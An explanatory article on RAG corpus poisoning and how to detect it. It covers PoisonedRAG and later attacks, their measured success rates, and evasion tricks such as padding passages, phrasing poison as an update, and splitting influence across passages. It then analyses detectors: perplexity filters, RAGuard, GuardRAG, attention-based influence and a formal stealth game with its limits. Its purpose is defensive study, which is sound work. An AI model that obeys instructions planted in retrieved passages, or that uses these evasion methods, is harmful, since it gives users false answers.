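# Detecting poisoned passages in retrieval-augmented generation: which injected texts stand out and which do not

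## Poisoning a retrieval system, and the numbers used to judge a detector

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer from documents outside its training data. A search component fetches passages that look relevant to a question, and the model writes its answer with those passages in the prompt. Researchers at Facebook introduced the method in 2020, and Bing, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews use versions of it. An operator can give the system new information by adding a document, without retraining the model. An attacker can also add a document by editing a Wikipedia page, putting up a website that the system's crawler reads, or working inside the company that keeps the documents. Security researchers call this poisoning. Detection means finding the attacker's passages among the others.

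### The path of one question

Take the question "Who wrote the theme song for *Mission: Impossible*?", whose correct answer is Lalo Schifrin. Before anyone asks it, the operator has split the source documents into short passages and run each one through an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a vector called its embedding. The stored passages make up the corpus. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes their length as a compromise, because long passages obscure their main point and short ones lose meaning.

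When the question comes in, the retriever embeds it too, and scores every passage $p$ in the corpus against the question $q$:

$$s(q,p) = \mathrm{sim}(f_Q(q),\, f_P(p))$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_P$ are the encoders for questions and passages (sometimes one network does both), and sim is usually the dot product of the two vectors or their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. The $k$ best-scoring passages form the retrieved set. Most poisoning experiments use $k = 5$. Some systems first fetch a longer list and let a reranker, a slower model that compares question and passage more closely, pick the best $k$. The system then pastes the question and the retrieved set into a prompt, and a language model, called the generator, writes "Lalo Schifrin", but no step checks whether the passages are true.

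### What a poisoned passage has to do

Most later work on detection starts from an attack that Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, described. The attacker picks a target question and a target answer, say "John Williams" for the theme song above, and inserts poisoned passages into the corpus. Each passage has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that it scores high enough to enter the retrieved set for the target question, since a passage in sixth place does nothing when $k$ is 5. The generation condition is that, once there, it leads the generator to the target answer. Zou and colleagues make this concrete by asking whether the generator would give the target answer with that passage as its only context. (There is a good reason to expect that meeting both conditions leaves a trace, which the next section takes up.)

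The conditions can conflict. A copy of the question is as close to it as possible in embedding space, but contains no answer. PoisonedRAG therefore uses a separate part of the passage to meet each condition. One part states the false claim in about thirty words of fluent prose written by a language model. The other part secures retrieval. In the black-box version, the attacker can neither inspect nor query the retriever, and uses the target question as this part. This practice later distorted many tests of detectors. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and adjusts the words to raise the similarity score, which produces barely coherent text. Neither version requires access to the generator or the ability to read the corpus.

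The headline results date from 2024 and used models of that time. Zou and colleagues inserted five poisoned passages per target question, with 100 target questions per dataset and a retriever called Contriever. In the black-box version, the attacker does not know the retriever's parameters. On Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google queries over 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, this version had an attack success rate of 97% with PaLM 2 and GPT-4 as generators and 92% with GPT-3.5. Across the same three generators, the rate was 93% to 99% on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one passage, and 89% to 92% on MS MARCO, which is built from Bing queries. An attacker who knew the parameters did little better, with a rate of 97% to 99% on NQ. In the black-box version, the retriever returned poisoned passages for only 0.3% of 1,000 non-target questions, and none of the answers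 changed, so an operator who monitors general answer quality would not notice the attack.

On NQ, each part of the passage is less effective without the other. With PaLM 2, the question alone filled the whole retrieved set but succeeded only 3% of the time, while the false claim alone filled about half the set and succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the claim alone filled 99% of the set and succeeded on every target question. A detector that looks only for the question would miss an attack that uses the claim alone.

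Success also depends on the corruption fraction, the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned. In the same NQ experiment, the attack succeeded 48% of the time with one poisoned passage among five, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with all five.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reran the black-box version of the attack on NQ, with GPT-4o-mini both writing the poisoned passages and answering the questions, and measured a success rate of only 62%. When GPT-4.1 wrote the passages and GPT-4o-mini still answered, success rose to 84%, even though poisoned passages filled slightly fewer of the retrieved places (93%, against 96%). The weaker writer, rather than the newer generator, therefore seems to explain most of the drop. *ToxicRAG* (2026) likewise found that rival attacks often placed more poison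 in the retrieved set, yet its own attack had the higher success rate in most combinations of dataset and model, though these were single runs. More recent generators are still vulnerable, but to very different degrees. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), which tested a different poisoning attack, measured success rates of 46.7% with GPT-5.3, 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% with Llama 4.

The corpus also affects how often the attack succeeds. When Zhang and colleagues added five correct passages per target question to NQ, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11%, and with thirty it fell to 3%. However, each added passage opened with the target question, which is the same method the attacker uses to get poisoned passages retrieved. An ordinary corpus with plenty of correct material would probably displace fewer poisoned passages.

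### Aims and budgets

PoisonedRAG supplies a false claim to get the generator to give a false answer. Other attacks put an instruction in the passage that tells the generator what to reply. Mu and colleagues classify these as "indirect attacks", separate from data poisoning. The distinction matters for detection because few honest reference texts contain instructions for a language model. A third kind of attack aims to make the generator refuse to answer. Generators in RAG systems are commonly prompted to say "I don't know" when the passages contain no answer, so such a refusal looks like normal behavior. The attack may target one question or any question that contains a trigger word chosen by the attacker.

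Zhang and colleagues ran all of these on NQ with Contriever, cosine similarity, $k = 5$, GPT-4o-mini and no defence:

| Aim | Means | Access to the retriever | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | False claim (PoisonedRAG, black-box) | None | 62% |
| False answer | False claim built to work alone (CorruptRAG-AK) | None | 88% |
| False answer | Embedded instruction | None | 94% |
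| Refusal of one question | Embedded instruction | None | 85% |
| Refusal of one question | Text that leads the generator to decline | None | 87% |
| Refusal on a trigger word | Optimised passage (BadRAG) | Parameters | 35% |

The false-answer, refusal and trigger attacks target different questions, so small differences between those groups mean little. The last figure also depends on how the retriever measures similarity. With the dot product instead of cosine similarity, BadRAG rose to 81%, and a related attack, Phantom, rose from 0% to 97%. The dot product grows with the length of a vector, so an attacker who knows the parameters can also raise a passage's score by making its vector longer.

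Attacks also differ in how many passages they inject. PoisonedRAG uses five per target question and can fill the whole retrieved set with them. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) notes that later attacks need only one. CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG are examples. When $k$ is 5, a single poisoned passage competes with four clean ones, so its claim has to be more persuasive. This helps the attack when there are many correct passages. On NQ with five extra correct passages per question, CorruptRAG-AK still succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 11% for PoisonedRAG, although it held a smaller share of the retrieved set. The benchmark let CorruptRAG-AK insert several passages too, so the difference is in how effective each passage is. The number of passages also matters for detection, because a defender can use the agreement between several poisoned passages to find them, but can't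 do this with only one.

Attack success rate is a rough measure. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the target answer appeared anywhere in the output. They counted one output that named John Williams as the composer of *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then correctly credited Andrew Lloyd Webber. When they read the answers themselves, GPT-4's rate on NQ fell from 97% to 92%. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without poison and with and without a defence. They found that some defences introduced the target answer where it had not appeared before, and that the ranking of defences could change with the criterion for success. Attack success rate also describes the whole system, so a low value may mean that a detector caught the poison or that the generator ignored it.

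### A score and a threshold

Here, an anomaly detector gives each passage a score for how suspicious it looks and flags every passage that scores above a threshold. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues includes two simple detectors. One scores a passage by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model (Llama 2 in their tests) predicts the text, and the other by the length of its embedding vector.

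Suppose a detector has scored ten passages, four of them poisoned. The numbers are invented.

| Passage | Score | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | poisoned |
| B | 0.88 | poisoned |
| C | 0.62 | clean |
| D | 0.57 | poisoned |
| E | 0.44 | clean |
| F | 0.39 | poisoned |
| G | 0.31 | clean |
| H | 0.22 | clean |
| I | 0.15 | clean |
| J | 0.08 | clean |

With the threshold at 0.50, the detector flags A, B, C and D. It misses one of the four poisoned passages, F, for a miss rate of 25%, and wrongly flags one of the six clean passages, C, for a false-positive rate of 17%. Together, these two rates are the operating point. Raising the threshold to 0.70 gives a miss rate of 50% and no false positives, while lowering it to 0.35 catches all the poison but flags a third of the clean passages. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a miss rate of zero. Plain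 accuracy, the share of all passages classified correctly, is misleading on a real corpus because a detector that flags nothing is almost perfectly accurate when only a handful of 2.7 million passages are poisoned.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold. Four poisoned and six clean passages make 24 pairs of one poisoned and one clean passage, and the poisoned passage has the higher score in 21 of them (A and B outscore all six clean passages, D outscores five, and F outscores four). The AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875, compared with 0.5 for chance.

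Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can stay the same while a detector with a fixed threshold stops working. Suppose the attacker rewords A and B so that they score 0.68 and 0.65. Both still score above every clean passage and the AUROC is still 0.875, but at a threshold of 0.70 the miss rate rises from 50% to 100%. Kumar and Sahaym found a similar effect on a medical corpus when they padded poisoned passages with shuffled words to match the length of clean ones. A detector they had trained themselves still had an AUROC of 0.953, but its miss rate at the threshold in use rose from 0% to 98.6%. Before the padding, the detector had wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of clean passages at that threshold, averaged over four corpora. Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false positives lowered the miss rate to 32.1%.

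### Where a detector can sit

A detector at ingestion examines passages as they enter the corpus. It can look for duplicates, check where a document came from, or compute perplexity, and these checks can be slow. But it doesn't have the user's question, so it can't detect that a passage fits one particular question suspiciously well.

A detector that runs after retrieval can use the question and compare the retrieved passages with one another, but it adds to the user's wait. Kumar and Sahaym timed several methods on an ordinary desktop processor. A near-duplicate check took under a millisecond per question, perplexity scoring with the small model GPT-2 took half a second, and a model that checks for contradictions between passages took more than seven seconds.

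GuardRAG, a recent detector of this type, fetches ten candidate passages, groups similar ones and removes the most suspicious group before passing the rest to the generator. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested it against black-box PoisonedRAG with five poisoned passages per question. It had a miss rate of 0% and a false-positive rate of 6% on NQ, and 5% and 10% on MS MARCO. Miss rate and attack success rate need separate reporting because the effect of missed passages depends on the generator. On MS MARCO, the filter removed the same share of poison whichever generator followed it, but the attack succeeded 2% of the time with GPT-4o, 6% with GPT-5 and 20% with Llama-2-7B.

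During generation, a defender can monitor how much attention the generator gives each passage. Another approach is to have the generator answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers, which limits the effect of one poisoned passage without identifying it. Because this defence doesn't flag passages, it has no miss rate and must be judged by attack success rate instead.

After the generator answers, a defender can inspect its internal activations for signs that poisoned passages influenced the answer, or trace a wrong answer back to the passages responsible and delete them. Tracing usually starts from a complaint, so at least one user has already received the false answer, but the defender knows which question to investigate.

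## Why a successful injection should leave a trace

A poisoned passage that changes an answer has to outweigh the clean passages around it. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) base a general case for detection on this. If one passage in ten determines the answer despite the other nine, it has more influence than a passage normally has, and a defender who can measure influence can find it. The attacker can improve the passage's prose but can't remove its influence without undoing the attack.

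The argument concerns the generation condition and assumes that the poisoned passage has been retrieved. The retrieval condition is less useful to a defender because, as *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out, retrieval selects passages for their closeness to the question, so the clean passages in the retrieved set are close to it too.

### The premises

For example, one question in RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, is how many of the six planned central towers of Barcelona's Sagrada Família are complete. The correct answer was five. Choudhary and colleagues added a passage to the retrieved set that gave the number as three, and Llama 2 answered three.

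Their case for detection needs four premises:

- The attacker controls a minority of the retrieved set.
- The clean passages agree on the correct answer, and at least two of them support it.
- The attack aims at the content of the answer, and the answer does change.
- The defender can measure how much each passage contributed to the answer.

If a few passages changed an answer on which the majority agreed, those few had unusual influence, and a defender who can measure influence can find them. The setting otherwise favors the attacker, who knows the whole system and every passage in the corpus but can only add passages, not edit or delete them.

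Ideally, the defender would compute how likely the system is to give the target answer when a particular passage is in the retrieved set. Choudhary and colleagues instead use the generator's attention weights, which record how strongly each word of the answer draws on each word of the prompt. They call these weights a proxy and don't claim that they measure cause. For a closed model such as GPT-4o, whose weights outsiders can't read, they use the attention from a separate open model, which makes the proxy even less direct.

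The argument depends mainly on the premise about agreement. If the clean passages that state the answer outnumber the poisoned ones, and each can be understood alone, a defender can have the generator answer from each passage separately, take the most common answer, and compare it with the answer from the whole set. If most passages lead to "five" but the whole set leads to "three", something in the set has overridden the majority. This only works when single passages contain the answer. On HotpotQA they often do not, and Choudhary and colleagues report that generators working from one passage at a time always replied "I don't know", which leaves no majority answer to compare with.

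### Where a premise fails

Suppose three of five retrieved passages credit John Williams with the theme from *Mission: Impossible* and two credit Lalo Schifrin. An attacker could have produced this set by writing the three Williams passages or, if Williams really had composed the theme, by writing the two Schifrin passages. The defender therefore can't determine from the claims alone which group to remove. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee robustness against a poisoned majority without an outside source of truth. Measuring each passage's influence on the answer doesn't help either, because the influence is divided among several poisoned passages and each one looks ordinary.

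PoisonedRAG's five passages can fill a whole retrieved set of five. How often poison forms a majority depends on the retriever and the corpus, and a later section gives the measurements. A poisoned majority limits methods that trust the majority more than it limits detection in general. Passages from one attacker may resemble each other or come from one website, and neither clue depends on whether poisoned passages are the majority. GuardRAG, for instance, uses the resemblance.

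A question that only one clean passage answers causes the opposite problem. For example, a single memo in a company's document store might give the travel allowance for a certain office, while nine other retrieved passages discuss travel in general. The generator should rely almost entirely on the memo. The memo's influence is then as disproportionate as that of a successful poisoned passage, and a filter that removes it removes the correct answer. This is why the premise requires at least two clean passages with the answer. If one clean and one poisoned passage give rival answers, the retrieved set again contains nothing that shows which is correct.

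Uneven influence is also fairly common without an attack. The attention filter that Choudhary and colleagues built removed at least one passage from about 24% of clean retrieved sets, averaged across two models (Mistral-7B and Llama 2) and three datasets. They accept this rate because losing one clean passage in ten rarely changes the answer. That is true when the other nine repeat the same fact, but not in the case of the memo.

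True corrections are harder still. The number of finished towers goes up over time, so a retrieved set might contain nine passages from when there were four and one new passage that reports the fifth. A generator that correctly answers "five" has let one passage override nine. Influence measures how much a passage changed the answer, regardless of which answer is true. Attackers already imitate such corrections. Kumar and Sahaym describe how CorruptRAG presents the false answer as what "the latest data confirms", while another attack, AuthChain, adds timestamps and signs of authority. A third attack, Purpose, words the poison as an update that doesn't contradict the older passages. To tell such a passage from an honest update, the defender needs evidence other than influence, such as a trustworthy date, a known source or a check against another collection. False alarms are also harmful here,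 because getting new information into the answers by adding a document is one of the main reasons to run a RAG system.

Some attacks target something other than the content of the answer. Choudhary and colleagues limit their claims to poisoned passages whose words contain or strongly imply a target answer, and leave attacks on style or private data to future work. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) describes poisoning that promotes a brand or phrase even when it is unrelated to the question. A passage might lead the generator to answer the question about the towers correctly and then recommend a hotel. The clean passages do not mention hotels, so the poisoned passage has no majority to override. A defender could still trace the recommendation to the one passage that mentions the hotel, but any clean passage that supplies a detail the others lack would look the same.

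The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) sorts attacks by whether they damage accuracy, fairness or privacy. The influence argument applies mainly to attacks that damage accuracy. Attacks that make the generator refuse to answer are a borderline case. If the clean passages agree on an answer and the system declines to give it, a minority of the passages has determined the output, but the refusal contains no false claim that a defender could match to the words of a passage.

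### Stealth against effect

Choudhary and colleagues call the trade-off between stealth and effectiveness fundamental because an attack that works must have anomalous influence. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) notes that very effective poisoned documents may also be easy to identify when they contain unnatural phrasing, heavy repetition or explicit adversarial claims. But these faults come from how attackers wrote the text, and a better writer can remove them. The attack in *SilentRetrieval* (2026), which measures stealth by perplexity, keeps its perplexity close to that of normal text and still has some effect on the answers.

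When a fluent injected passage overrides nine others, its influence on the answer may be no harder to detect than that of a less fluent one. Calling an attack "stealthy" therefore means little without specifying which measurement it is supposed to pass.

The trade-off from influence is stronger than the one from wording, but it assumes that the number of poisoned passages and the quality of the clean evidence are fixed, and an attacker can change both. Adding poisoned passages raises the success rate, as Zou and colleagues found, and also divides the influence among them, which makes each one harder to detect by this measure. But the attacker then has to plant more passages, and they resemble each other more. An attacker can also pick questions with little clean evidence, where ordinary influence is enough. With one poisoned passage in ten and plenty of clean evidence, the trade-off does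 seem to limit attackers. Attacks that Choudhary and colleagues optimised against their own filter succeeded at most 35% of the time, after hours of computing per question.

### A game that defines stealth

Choudhary and colleagues define a Stealth Attack Distinguishability Game to make "stealth" precise without tying it to one detector. Cryptographers use similar games to define what it means for a cipher to hide a message. This one has an arbiter, an attacker and a defender, and it limits the corruption fraction to $\epsilon$.

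1. The arbiter draws a question and a target answer, and retrieves $k$ passages from the clean corpus. These form the clean set.
2. The attacker writes up to $\epsilon k$ poisoned passages (rounded down). The arbiter adds them to the corpus and retrieves again, which gives the corrupted set.
3. The arbiter tosses a fair coin to decide the order, then hands the defender the question and both sets. The defender has no access to the corpus.
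4. The defender names one set as corrupted, and wins if that is correct.

A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. The defender's advantage is the distance from that rate:

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \left|\Pr[\text{defender wins}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The defender's advantage runs from 0 to 0.5. An attack is $\tau$-stealthy if no efficient defender has an advantage greater than $\tau$. A defender is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, and it may use randomness. A perfectly stealthy attack has $\tau = 0$.

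The definition covers every efficient defender, so refuting stealth is much easier than establishing it. If one defender wins 78% of games, its advantage is 0.28, and the attack is not $\tau$-stealthy for any $\tau$ below 0.28. A defender who wins only half the games doesn't show that the attack is stealthy, since another might do better. The definition also doesn't require the attack to work. Someone who plants a harmless paragraph from an encyclopedia could be almost perfectly stealthy, so $\tau$ is only meaningful alongside an attack success rate.

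The 78% figure is the average Choudhary and colleagues measured for a defender who picks the set with more uneven attention. They tested four open models of seven or eight billion parameters on NQ and two versions of RealtimeQA, with one poisoned passage in ten. They counted only attacks that had already succeeded against an undefended system, which is the right group for testing the influence argument. Results ranged from 41% to 99%, depending on the model, the dataset, the attack and how many words of each passage the measure included.

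The defender may be winning for reasons other than influence. The PoisonedRAG passages in this test stated the false claim twice, to help one passage prevail against nine, so they averaged about 390 characters, against 190 for clean ones. Kumar and Sahaym list this repetition among the features of test sets that can be mistaken for a real sign of poisoning, and a defender who just chose the longer set might also have won often. The prompt-injection passages, which carried an instruction to give the target answer, are better evidence that influence matters. They were no longer than clean passages, yet the defender won 84% of those games on average across the published results, against 73% for PoisonedRAG.

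A deployed detector, however, has less information than the defender in the game. The defender has a clean set and a corrupted set for the same question, and knows that exactly one of them is corrupted. With one planted passage in ten, the two sets also share nine passages, so the defender could compare only the two that differ. A deployed detector receives one set, usually clean, and has to judge it without a second set for comparison.

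Invented scores for three questions show how much the comparison helps. A higher score means more uneven influence.

| Question | Clean set | Corrupted set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 60 |

In the game, the defender picks the higher score for each question and wins every time. A deployed detector needs one threshold for all three questions. To catch every corrupted set, it must flag scores of 20 and above, which also flags two of the three clean sets. The AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67, because a corrupted set outscores a clean one in only six of the nine possible pairs. Scores differ more between questions than poisoning changes them within any one question, and the game removes this difficulty by comparing scores only within a question. A high win rate in the game is evidence that poisoning changes the score, but it doesn't supply an operating point for a deployed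 detector.

### The limit on any detector

Without the clean twin, how well a detector can do depends on how far the distributions of clean and poisoned material overlap. The standard measure is the total variation distance (TV). It is the largest difference, over all possible events $E$, between the probability of $E$ under one distribution and under the other:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \max_E \left|\Pr[\text{poisoned} \in E] - \Pr[\text{clean} \in E]\right|$$

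The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of attacker and clean passages is 0 when they are the same and 1 when they never overlap. If 25% of an attacker's passages contain the phrase "recent reports confirm" and 5% of clean passages do, TV is at least 0.20. It might be higher, because some other feature might differ more.

Any detector with a fixed threshold flags some collection of texts, and "the text is in that collection" is one of the events in the definition. The share of poison that the detector catches (one minus its miss rate) therefore exceeds its false-positive rate by at most TV:

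$$(1 - \text{miss rate}) - \text{false-positive rate} \le \mathrm{TV}$$

This holds for every possible test, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned the inequality into a limit on AUROC. They were studying how to tell machine-written from human text, but their theorem applies to any two distributions. AUROC equals the area under the curve that plots the share of poison caught against the false-positive rate, as the threshold moves. On that plot the curve can never rise more than TV above the diagonal, nor above 1. The part of the unit square that stays out of reach is a triangle with two sides of length $1 - \mathrm{TV}$, and its area is $(1-\mathrm{TV})^2/2$. Subtracting it from 1 gives

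$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

With TV at 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best possible detector catches 21% of the poison and misses at least 79%. Larger distances give these limits:

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most poison caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.68 | 21% |
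| 0.50 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | 56% |
| 0.89 | 0.99 | 90% |

Catching most poisoned passages with few false alarms requires far more separation than reaching a respectable AUROC. At a TV of 0.55, an AUROC of 0.90 is possible, but almost half the poisoned passages must get through at a 1% false-positive rate. Catching 90% of them at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89. These figures are for the best possible detector, and a real one may do much worse. Sadasivan and colleagues also show that their upper limit on AUROC can't be lowered in general, because for any distribution of clean text one can construct a second distribution and a detector that reach that limit exactly.

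TV depends on the attack, the corpus and the information the detector receives. A poisoned passage may have almost the same distribution as clean text when the detector receives only the passage, but a very different one when it also receives the question, the other retrieved passages and the answer. Additional information can raise TV but never lower it, because the detector can ignore it. Sadasivan and colleagues expect machine-written text to become harder to detect as language models imitate people more closely, and the same should be true of poison when the detector uses only its wording. If the premises of the influence argument hold, TV over the whole exchange can't fall to zero while the attack still works.

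A defender can also raise TV by examining several passages from the same attacker together. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty et al., 2023) proves that TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows, as long as the two sources differ at all. For example, the phrase that appears in 25% of poisoned and 5% of clean passages will appear in at least one of five independent passages 76% of the time if all five are poisoned and 23% of the time if all are clean. The lower bound on TV therefore rises from 0.20 for one passage to more than 0.5 for five.

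Sadasivan and colleagues reply that a detector may not have many samples, and that sentences from one document are rarely independent. Both objections have some force in RAG. Five passages written from one prompt for one question are hardly independent. A defender also may not know which passages belong together, and an attack that needs only one passage leaves a single sample.

### A trace, a feasible test and a working detector

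Papers on detection can easily confuse the claims that a trace exists, that it can be computed in reasonable time, and that a particular detector finds it. A large total variation distance (TV) between poisoned and clean passages establishes only the first. It guarantees that some rule separates much of the poison from the clean material, but that rule might be impossible to find or too slow to run.

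Sadasivan and colleagues note that a language model usually picks its words with a pseudorandom number generator, which expands a short number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. For a given prompt, the model can produce at most one text per seed. A person is extraordinarily unlikely to write one of those texts, so TV between the model's output and human writing is almost 1, and in theory a nearly perfect detector exists. But a defender who doesn't know the seed would have to work through an astronomical number of possibilities to use it. Sadasivan and colleagues therefore define a computational version of TV that includes only events an efficient program can recognise, and show that the same AUROC limit holds with this smaller number in place of TV.

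A detector may miss a trace even when an efficient program can compute it. The detector that Kumar and Sahaym tried on padded medical passages had an AUROC of 0.953 but missed nearly all the poison at its threshold. By the AUROC limit, an AUROC that high requires a TV of at least 0.69, so the poison left a large trace, and the detector's own scores contained it.

*InceptionRAG* (2026) describes an attack that seems to evade detection because of how the defence measures influence. The attack uses two passages that have little effect separately and relies on the generator to draw the false conclusion from both. On NQ, against an attention-based defence, it succeeded 72.3% of the time and evaded the defence 90.4% of the time, while earlier attacks reached at most 16.7% and 51.6%. Its success rate stayed high when clean passages outnumbered poisoned ones by four to one, so the pair must still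 have outweighed the clean majority, as the influence argument requires. But the filter by Choudhary and colleagues, which the attack was built to evade, scores each passage by its own share of attention, so two passages that exert their influence jointly may each look unremarkable.

Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether a defender can always compute the trace efficiently. They ask whether an attacker could construct poison whose influence is present in the data but computationally infeasible to detect. Since their definition of stealth covers only efficient defenders, such an attack would be stealthy despite its trace, and no improvement to filters like theirs could make it feasible to detect.

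With the small retrieved sets now in use, measuring influence looks feasible but computationally heavy. Ten passages contain 385 groups of one to four, and a defender could rerun the generator without each group to see whether the answer changes. That would be far too slow for a live service, though perhaps acceptable when investigating a complaint. The defender would then know which groups the answer depended on, but would still have to work out whether each one was poison, a true correction or the only source of the answer.

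## Checking the wording of a passage

The wording of a passage is the easiest thing for a defender to check, because they need neither the generator nor the user's question. Defenders usually score wording by perplexity, which works well on attacks that produce strings of words no person would write, but much less well on poisoned passages written by a language model.

### Perplexity

A language model processes a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the tokens before it. For a passage of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, perplexity is the exponential of the mean negative log-probability per token:

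$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Suppose the model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 1.39 and 2.08, their mean is 1.39, and the exponential of 1.39 is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from four equally likely ones.

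One surprising token raises the perplexity of a short text much more than that of a long one. If the fourth token had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.125, the perplexity would be 13.4. In a 100-token passage whose other 99 tokens have a perplexity of 4, the same token would raise the perplexity only to 4.2. Perplexity also depends on the model that computes the probabilities, so a value from GPT-2 isn't comparable with one from Llama 2.

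Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, studied an attack that this score detects easily. The attacker knows the retriever's parameters and wants one passage to appear for a whole group of questions. An algorithm replaces the passage's tokens to raise its similarity to those questions, without regard to grammar. The result is about 50 tokens of mostly unrelated words. A passage aimed at basketball questions, for example, has "bulls" and "baskets" next to "cinematography" and "arbitration". When Zhong and colleagues scored ten such passages with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the average log-probability separated them from Wikipedia text "almost perfectly". (The passages also have unusually long embedding vectors, which the next section covers.)

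This result appears as a plot, without a false-positive rate, and ten passages are too few to establish a low miss rate. Even a filter that caught all ten could have a true miss rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

These passages also meet only the retrieval condition. To produce a chosen answer, the attacker has to include a readable claim, which makes retrieval harder. Zhong and colleagues tried this by fixing a false sentence at the start of each passage and optimising only the rest. With Contriever on NQ, at least one of ten ordinary adversarial passages appeared in the top 20 results for 98.1% of test questions. Fixing the sentence lowered this to 59.6%, and with a single passage the rate fell from 84.2% to 11.7%. Such passages are partly fluent and partly gibberish, so perplexity over the whole passage is a poor test for them.

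### An odd string in an ordinary passage

Suppose a passage has 100 tokens. Ninety are ordinary prose with a mean negative log-probability of 3, or a perplexity of about 20. The other ten form an odd string with a mean of 8, or a perplexity of about 3,000. The mean for the whole passage is 3.5, so its perplexity is 33. That would be unremarkable among the clean NQ passages that Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) measured with Llama 2 in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, which had an average perplexity of 29 and a standard deviation of 101.

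Scoring the two halves separately makes the string easier to find. If all ten odd tokens are in the first half, its mean is 4 and its perplexity 55, while the second half stays at 20. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, built a filter called RAGuard on this comparison. It works as follows:

1. The system retrieves three times as many passages as it needs, so 15 when $k$ is 5. This brings in more clean passages to replace the ones that the filter removes.
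2. The filter splits each passage in two, near the middle or at a punctuation mark, and computes the mean negative log-probability of each part.
3. It flags the passage if the difference between the two parts is among the highest or lowest 2.5% of differences in a reference sample of 1,000 passages from the corpus.
4. It also flags the passage if the higher of the two values is in the top 2.5%. This catches passages in which both parts are odd and the difference is therefore small.
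5. It flags the passage if its similarity to the question is in the top 2.5%. This is meant for fluent passages that contain the question or a close imitation of it.
6. It removes every passage that fails any of these tests and gives the best $k$ of the rest to the generator.

Cheng and colleagues call the value in step 2 perplexity, although their formula leaves out the exponential. The omission doesn't change the order of the scores, but it makes the test respond to the ratio between the two perplexities rather than their difference. Parts with perplexities of 20 and 40 differ by 0.69 on this scale, and so do parts with 200 and 400. In the 100-token example, the difference is 1 and the higher value is 4.

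As described, the similarity test would remove almost all the retrieved passages, clean or poisoned. The retriever picks the 15 closest passages out of 2.7 million, so nearly all of them should be closer to the question than 97.5% of a random sample. Cheng and colleagues report false-positive rates far too low for that, so their experiments presumably used something other than a random sample as the reference. When Kumar and Sahaym re-implemented RAGuard, they avoided the problem by setting its thresholds on clean passages that the retriever had already selected for other questions.

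Cheng and colleagues focus on white-box attackers. They inserted five poisoned passages per question, using Contriever as the retriever and GPT-2 as the scoring model. Each cell below gives the miss rate and then the false-positive rate against PoisonedRAG. The windowed filter scores shorter stretches of a passage instead of the whole passage.

| Dataset | Whole-passage perplexity | Windowed perplexity | RAGuard |
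|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 40.7% / 69.7% | 29.2% / 20.4% | 3.8% / 2.8% |
| MS MARCO | 41.6% / 39.6% | 28.5% / 19.7% | 7.6% / 3.9% |
| HotpotQA | 58.7% / 70.4% | 27.4% / 19.3% | 5.9% / 9.9% |

The first column is a weak baseline. On NQ, the whole-passage filter caught 59.3% of the poisoned passages but flagged 69.7% of the clean ones, which is worse than flagging at random. When there was no attack, the same filter flagged only 19.7% of clean passages.

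RAGuard's figures are also hard to reconcile with its rule. On MS MARCO, the two perplexity tests alone caught 65.0% of the poison and the similarity test alone caught 20.2%. Together they can catch at most 85.2%, yet the reported figure for the full filter is 92.4%. On NQ, the difference and similarity tests together wrongly flagged 40.0% of clean passages. Adding the third test can only raise that rate, yet the reported rate for the full filter is 2.8%. The thresholds or the passages must have differed between these experiments, so the table is better evidence that comparing parts helps than of RAGuard's actual detection and false-positive rates.

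Kumar and Sahaym's version flagged an average of 9.8% of clean passages across four corpora, close to the 10% total of four 2.5% tails. On NQ, it missed 19.1% of black-box PoisonedRAG passages at a false-positive rate of 6.5%. When they deleted the target question from the start of each passage, it missed 76.3%, for reasons given in a later section.

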